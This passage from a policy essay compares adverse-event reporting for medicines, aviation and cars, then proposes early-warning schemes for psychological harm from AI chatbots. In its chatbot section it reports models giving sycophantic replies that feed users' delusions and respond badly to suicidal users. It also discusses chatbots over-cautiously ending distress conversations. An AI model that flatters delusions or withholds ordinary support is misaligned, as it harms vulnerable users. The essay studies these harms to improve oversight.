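Slow research cannot explain all of the delay in withdrawing drugs. For 71% of the 462 drugs, the best evidence before the first withdrawal was case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients, so regulators were evidently willing to act without a large study. They may still have waited for more cases, or for studies that came too late or never took place. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest suspending a drug while investigators look into a reported death. Something similar happened with natalizumab, which left the market after deaths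 and later returned with new safeguards.

These studies cannot show what would have happened without reporting schemes. They also include only drugs that some country eventually withdrew, so they omit cases where a report quickly led to a new warning that solved the problem.

A scheme can also start collecting reports before anyone has the power to act on them. Britain began licensing drugs by law only in 1971, seven years after the first Yellow Cards. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* describes how the new law covered only new drugs and left thousands of older ones in use without further review. One of these was Primodos, a hormone pregnancy test that some people suspected of causing birth defects. The government did not begin reviewing the older drugs until 1975, and it finished in 1990.

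### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their company, but it had no way to warn other airlines, as Hooey (2021) recounts in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*.

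The FAA wanted to hear about such mistakes, but as the regulator it could also fine pilots or suspend their licences. It therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots, to run a reporting system. The system opened in April 1976, and the FAA pays for most of the work.

A report form has a strip at the top with the reporter's name. NASA stamps the strip and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy, and analysts remove anything else that might identify the people involved. The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone. If it learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still record a violation, but FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

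- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days.

The receipt therefore works like insurance. A pilot who thinks a controller may have noticed a mistake has a selfish reason to report it, and other pilots can learn from the report. The protection does not cover reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names still on them.

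Two analysts screen each report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) within five working days, according to the *ASRS Program Briefing*. If they see a hazard, they alert whoever could correct it, such as an airport, a manufacturer or the FAA, but NASA cannot order anyone to act. By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

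NASA issued 2,100 of these alerts from 2007 to 2016 and received 887 replies, according to Connell's *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (2017), which has the best figures on what the alerts achieved.

| Reply to the alert | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Acted, or began to act, because of it | 33% |
| Had already begun to act | 15% |
| Agreed with the facts, but saw no problem or could not solve it | 10% |
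| Was still investigating | 4% |
| Disputed the facts | 21% |
| Needed more information | 13% |
| Had no authority over the matter, or had no need to reply | 4% |

Recipients reported about one action for every seven alerts, though some who never replied may also have acted. Many of the changes were small. Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a cross marking closed pavement, and the FAA corrected a chart that showed aircraft circling in the wrong direction. NASA says its reports also contributed to larger changes, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and other distractions during critical parts of a flight. NASA has an interest in presenting its programme as useful, but it acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

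### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Reporting systems, including NASA's, had received more than 18 reports a year of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters there. Some reports described helicopters flying too high and problems with controllers' communication, both of which contributed to the accident, as Price (2026) explained in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*.

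Investigators also counted 15,214 close encounters between October 2021 and December 2024, when 944,179 commercial flights arrived or departed. In 85 of these encounters, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically, Michigan Public reported. As with the 737 MAX, the FAA had evidence of the danger before the accident but did not prevent it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, blamed the FAA for much of this failure. Its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) states that the FAA had not analysed the data sufficiently and had not acted on recommendations from local controllers. The organisations involved knew little about one another's data, the problem NASA's system was meant to solve after the 1974 crash. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy,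 told reporters that the FAA's inaction was "stronger than an oversight", according to FlightGlobal.

The disruption each change would cause may help explain why reports led to a repainted cross in Los Angeles but not to a safer helicopter route in Washington. An airport can repaint a marking without inconveniencing anyone, but moving the route would have affected the Army and other helicopter operators, and reducing arrivals would have affected airlines. Forty-one days after the collision, the NTSB urgently recommended closing part of the route whenever aircraft were using certain runways. In May 2026, according to The Air Current, the FAA said it had fully addressed six of the board's nearly three dozen later recommendations.

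### Vehicle data and the General Motors ignition switch

In 2000 Firestone recalled millions of tyres whose treads could peel off at speed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) eventually linked more than 200 American deaths to the tyres, most in Ford Explorers. Ford had already replaced such tyres in other countries. Congress responded that year by passing the TREAD Act, which let NHTSA demand early-warning data from manufacturers.

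Every three months, vehicle manufacturers must report all claims and notices of deaths and injuries. They must also report recalls of similar vehicles abroad and supply counts of complaints, warranty claims and property damage, along with technical reports on certain faults. Drivers can complain directly to NHTSA.

NHTSA nevertheless missed a defect that caused at least 124 deaths, by the count in The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations*. The ignition switch in several General Motors (GM) cars could slip out of position if the driver's knee touched the keys. The engine then stopped, and the air bags no longer worked. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, more than ten years after NHTSA received the first complaints. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an official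 audit, reconstructed what happened in between:

| Date | What NHTSA received or did |
|---|---|
| September 2003 | A driver complains that her or his knee hit the keys and stopped the engine. Contractors file the complaint under headlight switches |
| June 2005 | A Chevrolet Cobalt owner identifies the switch and writes, "This is a safety/recall issue if there ever was one" |
| 2007 | Two employees read a police report on a fatal crash that links the switch to the air bags, but do not record the link |
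| November 2007 | A panel rejects a proposal to investigate air bag failures in 29 crashes with four deaths, and gives no written reason |
| 2008 | The employee who was monitoring the problem leaves, and nobody takes over |
| 2010 | Staff reconsider the proposal but drop it because complaints are falling |
| 2012–13 | Staff overlook 12 of 13 relevant technical reports, most of them because the software cannot read GM's new file format |

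The state trooper who wrote the 2007 police report had investigated a single crash and found five complaints about the switch on NHTSA's website. NHTSA had data on the whole country, but its staff did not understand when the air bags were supposed to inflate. They thought the air bags had failed because the drivers were not wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road.

The way manufacturers classified the reports made the connection harder to see. They had to choose among 24 broad codes, although a car may have more than 15,000 parts. GM filed similar accounts of the switch under both engine cooling and electrical faults, and it classified the fatal crash in the police report as involving none of the listed parts. NHTSA staff told the auditors that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid reporting a fire. NHTSA could inspect the companies' records but had never done so. Another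 manufacturer left out about 1,700 claims of death and injury and disclosed this itself in 2014.

NHTSA also had too few people to read what it received. In 2014 one employee spent roughly half of his working time screening about 330 complaints each working day, and set aside nine out of ten. The staff who interpreted the statistical tests had no training in statistics. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, they had not worked out what results to expect from cars without a defect, so they could not distinguish a real signal from chance. The proportional reporting ratio has a baseline built in, because it compares each drug with all the others.

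A lawsuit eventually exposed the defect. Brooke Melton of Georgia died in her Cobalt in 2010, and her parents sued GM. An engineer working for their lawyer compared switches from different years and found that GM had changed the design without changing the part number. Melton was not famous, and the press had paid little attention to her death, but her parents' lawyer could hire an expert and question GM's engineers under oath. NHTSA could have done the same with the complaints it already had.

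### Features that reduce the need for a prominent victim

The three schemes differ in ways that may explain their results.

| Feature | Yellow Card | NASA's aviation system | US vehicle data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost of reporting | Short form, no proof needed | Short form, protection from penalties | Easy for drivers, compulsory for manufacturers |
| Known exposure | Partly, from prescriptions | Yes, from flight records | Yes, from vehicles produced |
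| Independence | Run by the regulator | Separate from the regulator | Run by the regulator, but manufacturers classify their own reports |
| Staff who analyse | Specialist assessors | Two analysts screen each report | One first screener, little training |
| Power to compel a response | Yes | No | Yes, but NHTSA never inspected manufacturers' records |

Easy reporting helps people who have no lawyer and cannot interest a journalist. They can report harm when they only suspect its cause, and they do not have to accuse anyone publicly. However, under-reporting of 94% suggests that a short form is not enough by itself. Aviation reporting probably benefits from the protection pilots receive for filing reports.

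When an agency knows how many people used a product, it can compare rates of injury, so no single victim has to be especially convincing or sympathetic. But a comparison can miss a defect if it combines failures with different causes. In 2007 an NHTSA investigator compared complaints about air bags in the GM cars with those in similar models and found nothing unusual. He counted air bag failures from every cause, which could hide an excess due to the ignition switch.

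A reporting system's independence matters most when the person reporting has something to lose. A mechanic or air traffic controller can tell NASA about a hazard without first persuading an employer to admit it. An independent body can also classify reports without worrying about a company's liability.

Trained analysts can connect cases that seem unimportant on their own, as the Sydney obstetrician did with thalidomide when he compared three mothers' records. At NHTSA, an ordinary driver's complaint had little chance of reaching anyone who would compare it with others. A celebrity's crash might well have received more attention, but any complaint might have too if the agency had employed more people to read complaints.

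Officials with the power to compel a response can act without waiting for a scandal. NASA's system has prompted many changes without that power, so it may be unnecessary when the remedy is cheap. It is probably more important when the remedy is expensive, as in Washington. But NHTSA already had considerable power, and this made no difference while its staff did not recognise the defect.

### Groups that report less

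A scheme that treats every report equally will still favour groups that report more. Suppose analysts investigate a reaction once they have three reports of it. A group that reports 10% of its injuries will reach that number after about 30 injuries. A group that reports 2% will need about 150, so its members will wait longer for an investigation.

Onakpoya and colleagues found that African countries had withdrawn 63 drugs, compared with 309 in Europe. They cite an estimate that only 4% of African countries had even moderately developed systems for monitoring drug safety. Some of the drugs may never have been on sale in Africa, which would explain part of the gap.

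Before the Washington collision, the Army's system contained no reports of near misses in the area, although Army helicopters had been involved in them. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* recommended asking Army pilots what stopped them from reporting. Price noted that FAA controllers feared retaliation if they raised safety problems.

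Reporting also differs by occupation. In February 2026 NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots but only 260 from mechanics, about one for every 18 from the pilots. Labour statistics from 2011 counted roughly one aircraft mechanic for every three professional pilots, so the smaller number of mechanics explains only part of the gap. Mechanics may see fewer incidents, or they may have less to gain from the protection against penalties.

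Air traffic controllers also once reported little to NASA. The number of reports rose far above its historic level after the FAA gave controllers their own voluntary programme, which shared its reports with NASA, according to *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* by Rosenkrans (2012). Controllers are unlikely to have suddenly begun seeing many more hazards, so the earlier numbers were probably low because of the terms on which they could report.

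## Early warning for psychological harm from AI

No country runs a scheme for chatbots comparable to the Yellow Card scheme for medicines. Someone who believes a chatbot has harmed them can complain to the company, a consumer regulator or a support group, and each keeps its own files. The main sources of warnings in late 2026 detect different harms:

| Source | What it can detect | What it misses |
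|---|---|---|
| Company monitoring | Signs of distress in users' conversations | Diagnoses and what happened to the user |
| Public incident databases | Deaths and lawsuits that reach the press | Cases that no journalist reports |
| Human Line Project's form | Harm that users and families notice | People who never find the form |
| Coroners' reports in England and Wales | Deaths in which the coroner learns about the chatbot | All non-fatal harm |
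| Research on chat logs | What the chatbot wrote before and during a crisis | People who do not volunteer their logs |
| California's reporting duty, from July 2027 | Yearly number of referrals to crisis services | Delusions and dependence |
| EU serious-incident rules | Deaths and serious mental harm that a company links to its model | Cases the company does not link to its model |

### What companies, journalists and families can detect

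Companies have by far the most data. OpenAI's weekly estimates of psychosis, mania and suicidal intent came from searching its users' conversations, which nobody outside the company could have done. But if a user goes into hospital and stops using ChatGPT, the company sees only an inactive account. Publishing the results is also voluntary. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that, as of May 2026, Google had released no comparable figures for its chatbot Gemini.

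Mengesha and colleagues also searched two public databases of news reports about AI for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 described individual people, and the others were safety tests or general warnings. Software estimated that the entries covered two harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries about large numbers of users or chatbot characters. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general reports.

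The Human Line Project's form can pick up cases that never reach a newspaper. Its version for relatives and friends has questions about which product the person used, what harm followed and when, as Morrin and colleagues show. It has no questions about the model or the person's previous diagnoses. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's model several times in 2025, so a report that names only ChatGPT may not help much if an investigator suspects a particular update.

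Coroners have more authority. A coroner in England and Wales who finds a risk of future deaths must report it to whoever may be able to reduce it. The recipient has 56 days to reply in writing, and the Chief Coroner publishes most of the reports, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. A coroner can therefore make a company respond to a single death, whoever the dead person was. But the company doesn't have to change its product, and the coroner first has to find out that the person was using a chatbot.

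Chat logs let researchers see what the other sources only describe. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed conversations from people who reported psychological harm. It covered only 19 people, according to Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, but their logs contained more than 390,000 messages.

### What companies must report by law

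From 1 July 2027, companies that offer companion chatbots in California must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) also requires them to describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The Office will publish the data, which must not include personal information. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, but its definition of a companion chatbot may be broad enough to cover ChatGPT.

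The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in crisis, because the chatbot has more users, or because the company got better at recognising crises. A company could reduce it by detecting fewer cases. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required companies to undergo regular independent audits and to count how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Neither requirement is in the final law. The count would have been more useful than the number of referrals because it would have measured the chatbot's behaviour.

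The EU's AI Act has two sets of rules on serious incidents. One of them, Article 73, applies to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a psychological disease as serious harm if it prevents significant life activities, including everyday functioning, and also counts any condition that requires a stay in hospital. However, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it has little to apply to until the high-risk rules take effect. Even then, most ordinary chatbots would probably not count as high-risk.

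Article 55 matters more for products such as ChatGPT. It requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk". These rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, gives companies ten days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health, "mental and/or physical". The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model led to the harm. Companies that sign the code must also look for cases in news reports, social media and incident databases, and tell users how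 to report harm.

EU law therefore already formally covers serious mental harm from the leading chatbots. But the company decides whether a suspicion is reasonable. The Article 55 duty also applies only to the model's provider, so the maker of a companion app that uses another company's model is exempt from it. Mengesha and colleagues add that no one has to combine or publish the reports.

### How many cases would occur by coincidence

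A company that hears of a user's psychosis can reasonably reply that people became psychotic before chatbots existed. Suppose that 27 people in every 100,000 have a first psychotic episode each year. Morrin and colleagues give the number of weekly ChatGPT users as 900 million. If these users had the same risk as everyone else, and ChatGPT had no effect on it, the expected number of first episodes among them would be:

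900,000,000 × 27 ÷ 100,000 = 243,000 a year

That is about 4,700 a week. The true rate depends on the country and on what doctors count as psychosis, but a different rate would not change the conclusion. At 15 per 100,000 there would be 135,000 coincidental episodes a year, and at 40 there would be 360,000.

Most reported cases involve heavier use than average, but coincidence alone could produce the number of reports received even if only heavy users are counted. If 1% of users talk to ChatGPT for many hours a day, about 2,400 of them would have a first episode each year by coincidence. If one in ten of these people or their families wrote to a support group, it would receive about 120 reports in six months. The Human Line Project collected reports over about six months, and Morrin and colleagues' clinicians found delusions in 102 of them.

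By the same calculation, a real effect could easily go unnoticed. If ChatGPT caused 10,000 additional first episodes of psychosis a year, the total among its users would rise by only about 4%. Hospitals in any one city would see a handful of extra patients, and year-to-year variation would hide them. A case count therefore cannot show whether chatbots cause psychosis.

Transcripts can reveal faults in a chatbot that a count of cases cannot. A user may become ill while using a chatbot by coincidence, but coincidence does not explain why the chatbot told him that his neighbours were spying on him. Such a reply is a fault in the product whether or not it caused the illness, so a company can correct it before the cause is known.

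### Comparisons that could show a cause

To find out whether chatbots cause illness, researchers need to compare people who differ in their exposure but are otherwise alike.

| Comparison | Advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after a model update | The date of the change is known | Publicity or another new feature may coincide with it |
| Two versions at the same time | If the company assigns versions at random, the users are alike | Only the company can run the test |
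| Different products | Many people use each | Different people choose them |
| Light and heavy use | Companies already record it | Illness can cause heavy use |

Morrin and colleagues' reports show why it is hard to link harm to a particular update. In the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI released its most sycophantic update and also let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. More people were using chatbots too. Press coverage of delusions began in May, and the Human Line Project started collecting these reports in August, when people would have remembered recent events best. The dates are consistent with sycophancy causing the harm, but these other factors could explain them equally well.

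A company could avoid most of these problems by giving two versions to randomly chosen users during the same month. The number of cases it would need is roughly

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln r)²

where r is how many times higher the rate of illness is with one version than with the other. The two numbers in the first bracket set a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If one version doubled the rate, researchers would need about 65 cases. At 27 first episodes per 100,000 people a year, that means about a million users on each version for a month. If one version raised the rate by a fifth, they would need about 940 cases and 19 million users on each version. OpenAI has enough users for either test, but it does not know which of them became ill. Hospitals know who became ill, but usually not which model the patient was using.

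Comparisons between products can also mislead, because someone who chooses a companion app may be lonelier than someone who uses a chatbot for spreadsheets. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having different models reply to the same user messages in 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions. GPT-4o gave the kind of reply that feeds delusions 50% of the time, compared with 32% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 16% for the later GPT-5.4. Replies were also worse in longer conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%.

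This is a fair comparison of how the models behave, but the researchers measured the models' replies, not illness. The users' messages also stayed the same whatever the model wrote, whereas a real person might have calmed down after a more sensible answer. Another AI model judged the replies, and in an earlier check its judgements were correct about 78% of the time.

Comparing people by how much they use a chatbot is the easiest method but the least convincing, because illness can itself lead to heavy use, as *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* warns. An experiment could separate this effect from any harm the chatbot causes. A company could show break reminders to a randomly chosen half of its heaviest users. If fewer of them became ill than in the other half, the difference could not be due to who had chosen to use the chatbot heavily.

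These comparisons also have to account for growing use. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024, and that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of them. For 2025 they estimated 12 million conversations and 4 million bad responses. The number of bad responses rose by about two thirds, while the share of conversations with one fell from 60% to 33%. A campaigner could accurately quote the study to argue that the problem was growing, and a company could do the same to argue that its product was getting safer. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbots.

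### Proposals for better reporting

Au Yeung and colleagues suggest adapting the Yellow Card scheme. They argue that clinicians see patients but not how the model works, developers have the conversations but lack clinical training, and regulators have the power to act but receive no signal of harm. Clinicians would ask patients about chatbots as routinely as they ask about drugs, and record which products they use, for how long, whether they use them at night, and whether they would share transcripts. Regulators would collect the reports, pass them to researchers and developers, and check that the company had dealt with the problem. The Yellow Card website already has a page for reports about software, apps and AI. But the agency that runs the scheme regulates medicines and medical devices, and companies don't sell general-purpose chatbots as either.

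A scheme also needs a definition of what to report. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes including any unintended negative effect on a person's thinking, emotions, behaviour, relationships or mental health that follows the use of a digital system, without assuming that the system caused it. Reports would record the type of problem, its presumed mechanism and severity, the user's vulnerability and the features of the system. The definition would capture dependence and social withdrawal, which the label "AI psychosis" leaves out, but it is too broad for a compulsory scheme because it could also cover irritability after an argument with a chatbot.

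The American Medical Association (AMA) has more influence with legislators than most researchers. In 2026 it wrote to three groups in Congress asking for continuous safety monitoring and the reporting of adverse events (MedCity News, *AMA Calls on Congress to Improve Safeguards for AI Mental Health Chatbots*). The AMA also pointed out that well-designed tools could help patients who cannot find or afford care.

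Other researchers want access to the companies' own records. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* proposes that companies share anonymised data on adverse events through secure repositories, including borderline cases in which nobody was harmed. Researchers need those cases to tell which features of a conversation make harm more likely. In comments to the US Food and Drug Administration, scholars writing with Stanford HAI (2025), the university's institute for human-centred AI, asked for access to the same versions of chatbots that consumers use. Researchers normally test a version for software developers, which may lack the consumer product's memory and personality settings. The scholars also proposed an independent evaluator, modelled on the US standards agency that tests face recognition software.

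Harm may accumulate in groups with little power to complain, and a reporting form cannot solve that problem. Parthasarathy addresses it, and her main example is MiDAS, software that Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect unemployment fraud. It flagged about 40,000 people, many of them wrongly, and some lost their homes. A lawsuit won $20 million, but compensation took nine years. She recommends the approach of ANSES, the French agency that assesses risks to health, food and the environment. Government bodies, trade unions and other organisations can submit questions to it, and since 2022 its social scientists have interviewed the people a technology affects. A union of data workers could ask such an agency to investigate trauma without first finding a sympathetic victim. Parthasarathy sits on the agency's scientific council, so she is not a neutral judge of it. Its new approach is still young,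 as she acknowledges, and the agency only gives advice.

Insurers could act on less evidence than any of these bodies, as they did in 1918 when they refused to cover asbestos workers. An insurer might charge an AI company more if it kept no record of complaints, or exclude psychological injury from its policy. A higher premium would give the company a reason to improve its product years before a court ruled. An exclusion would mainly protect the insurer, as it did then, although it could also warn the company's investors. The largest AI companies may be rich enough to do without the insurance, so insurers would probably have the most influence over small companion apps, which often fall outside Article 55.

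### Objections and replies

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor, and removing names does not always make a conversation anonymous. Eight members of Moore's team checked short excerpts by hand for identifying details, and the team did not release the longer conversations because it could not reliably make them anonymous. The American Medical Association wants limits on how long companies keep data, which would protect users but could destroy evidence of harm. As a compromise, companies could delete conversations by default but keep them once the user reports harm. Researchers could also send their questions to the company and receive only totals, if an auditor checked the company's work.

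A reporting scheme could receive more reports than its staff can read. OpenAI estimates that about 560,000 users a week show signs of possible psychosis or mania. If each led to one report, an agency would need about 340 people to read them at the pace of the employee who screened American car complaints. Companies should therefore report deaths and hospital admissions individually and everything else as totals. A false alarm does less harm if the first response is easy to reverse. A company can return to an earlier model within days, but a woman cannot easily undo the removal of an implant.

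A record that links someone to "AI psychosis" could stigmatise them and affect their job or a custody dispute. Au Yeung and colleagues also warn that people may come to interpret their experiences through a label they first saw online or in a conversation with a chatbot. That would harm some of them and make the reports less reliable. A neutral term helps, and so does letting relatives and clinicians report without naming the patient. But anonymous reports make it harder for analysts to tell when two reports are about the same person.

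**Voluntary or compulsory reporting.** Under a voluntary scheme, the company that looks hardest for harm publishes the worst figures. OpenAI was criticised for its estimates, but critics had no figures to quote from companies that published none. Compulsory reporting removes this disadvantage but may encourage companies not to look for harm. The European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, doubts that this will hold in practice. The best system is probably the one Britain uses for medicines, in which manufacturers must report but patients and doctors can choose whether to. Employees of AI companies would also need protection like that given to pilots who report to NASA.

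**Loss of benefits.** Probably the most serious objection is that a reporting requirement could deprive people of help. In the surveys that *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites, between 24% and 49% of users turned to chatbots for their mental health. *Technological folie à deux*, which describes how a chatbot and a user can reinforce each other's beliefs, still expects many people to benefit from low-level support. If companies have to report every bad outcome, their safest course may be to end any conversation about distress and display a telephone number. Some users would then have nobody to talk to, and no reporting scheme would record that harm.

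The loss would fall on people with the fewest alternatives. An early-warning scheme should therefore also count refusals and abrupt referrals, and ask users whether the chatbot helped. Stanford HAI's scholars recommend assuming that people will keep using chatbots for support whatever the rules, and trying to make that use less dangerous.

### A triage rule that ignores prominence

Without a rule for which reports to investigate first, the staff who receive them are likely to start with whichever case is in the news. The following rule is an illustration, and its weights are arbitrary. Before scoring a report, a clerk removes the person's name, occupation and any mention of press coverage.

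| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| How serious was the harm? | Distress that passed | Treatment or loss of a job | Hospital admission or danger to life |
| What did the chatbot write? | It challenged the belief or suggested help | No transcript yet | It encouraged the belief or the harm |
| How many other people had similar harm with the same version in the past 90 days? | None | One or two | Three or more |
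| Could it happen again? | Company has fixed the fault | Partial fix | No change |

An investigator opens a case within five working days if a report's total score is at least five or if anyone has died. Staff keep the other reports and rescore them whenever a similar one arrives.

Suppose a film star with millions of followers spends a night posting that a chatbot has chosen her to deliver a message to humanity. Three hundred fans report it, but their reports count as one because they concern the same person. She recovers within two days without treatment and shares no transcript. Her case scores 0 for severity, 1 for the missing transcript, 0 for similar cases and 2 because the product has not changed. The total is 3, so her case waits.

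In the same week, a woman reports that her brother has spent three weeks in hospital. His transcript shows the chatbot agreeing that his colleagues were plotting against him, and two other people have reported something similar about the same version of the chatbot. Her report scores 2, 2, 1 and 2, a total of 7, and an investigator opens a case.

Fame does not lower anyone's score. If the film star later went into hospital and her transcript showed that the chatbot had encouraged her, her total would rise to 6 and she would get an investigation too. The score determines only whose records the investigator requests first, not whether the chatbot caused the illness. The rule cannot help people who never report, so the agency would have to look for them, for instance by asking psychiatric wards and data workers' unions.

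### Which delay each institution could shorten

A warning can stall because nobody notices the pattern, because the company does not admit it, or because nobody makes the company act.

| Institution | Delay it could shorten most | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Company monitoring | Detection | Independent checks and a duty to publish |
| Human Line Project's form or a Yellow Card channel | Detection | Questions about the model version and dates |
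| Public incident databases | Acknowledgement, slightly | Separate counts of people and news stories |
| Coroners' reports | Acknowledgement | Routine questions about chatbot use |
| Research on chat logs | Detection and acknowledgement | Access to companies' data |
| California's reporting duty | Acknowledgement | Counts of what the chatbot did |
| EU serious-incident rules | Action | Published reports and enough staff to read them |
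| French-style agency | Detection among groups that rarely complain | A regulator that must answer its advice |
| Insurers | Action | Data on claims and settlements |

The delay before action is the hardest to shorten, because most of these institutions can only publish what they find. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand information, obtain access to a model and order a recall. But such powers achieve little if nobody connects the reports of harm, as happened with General Motors' ignition switch.
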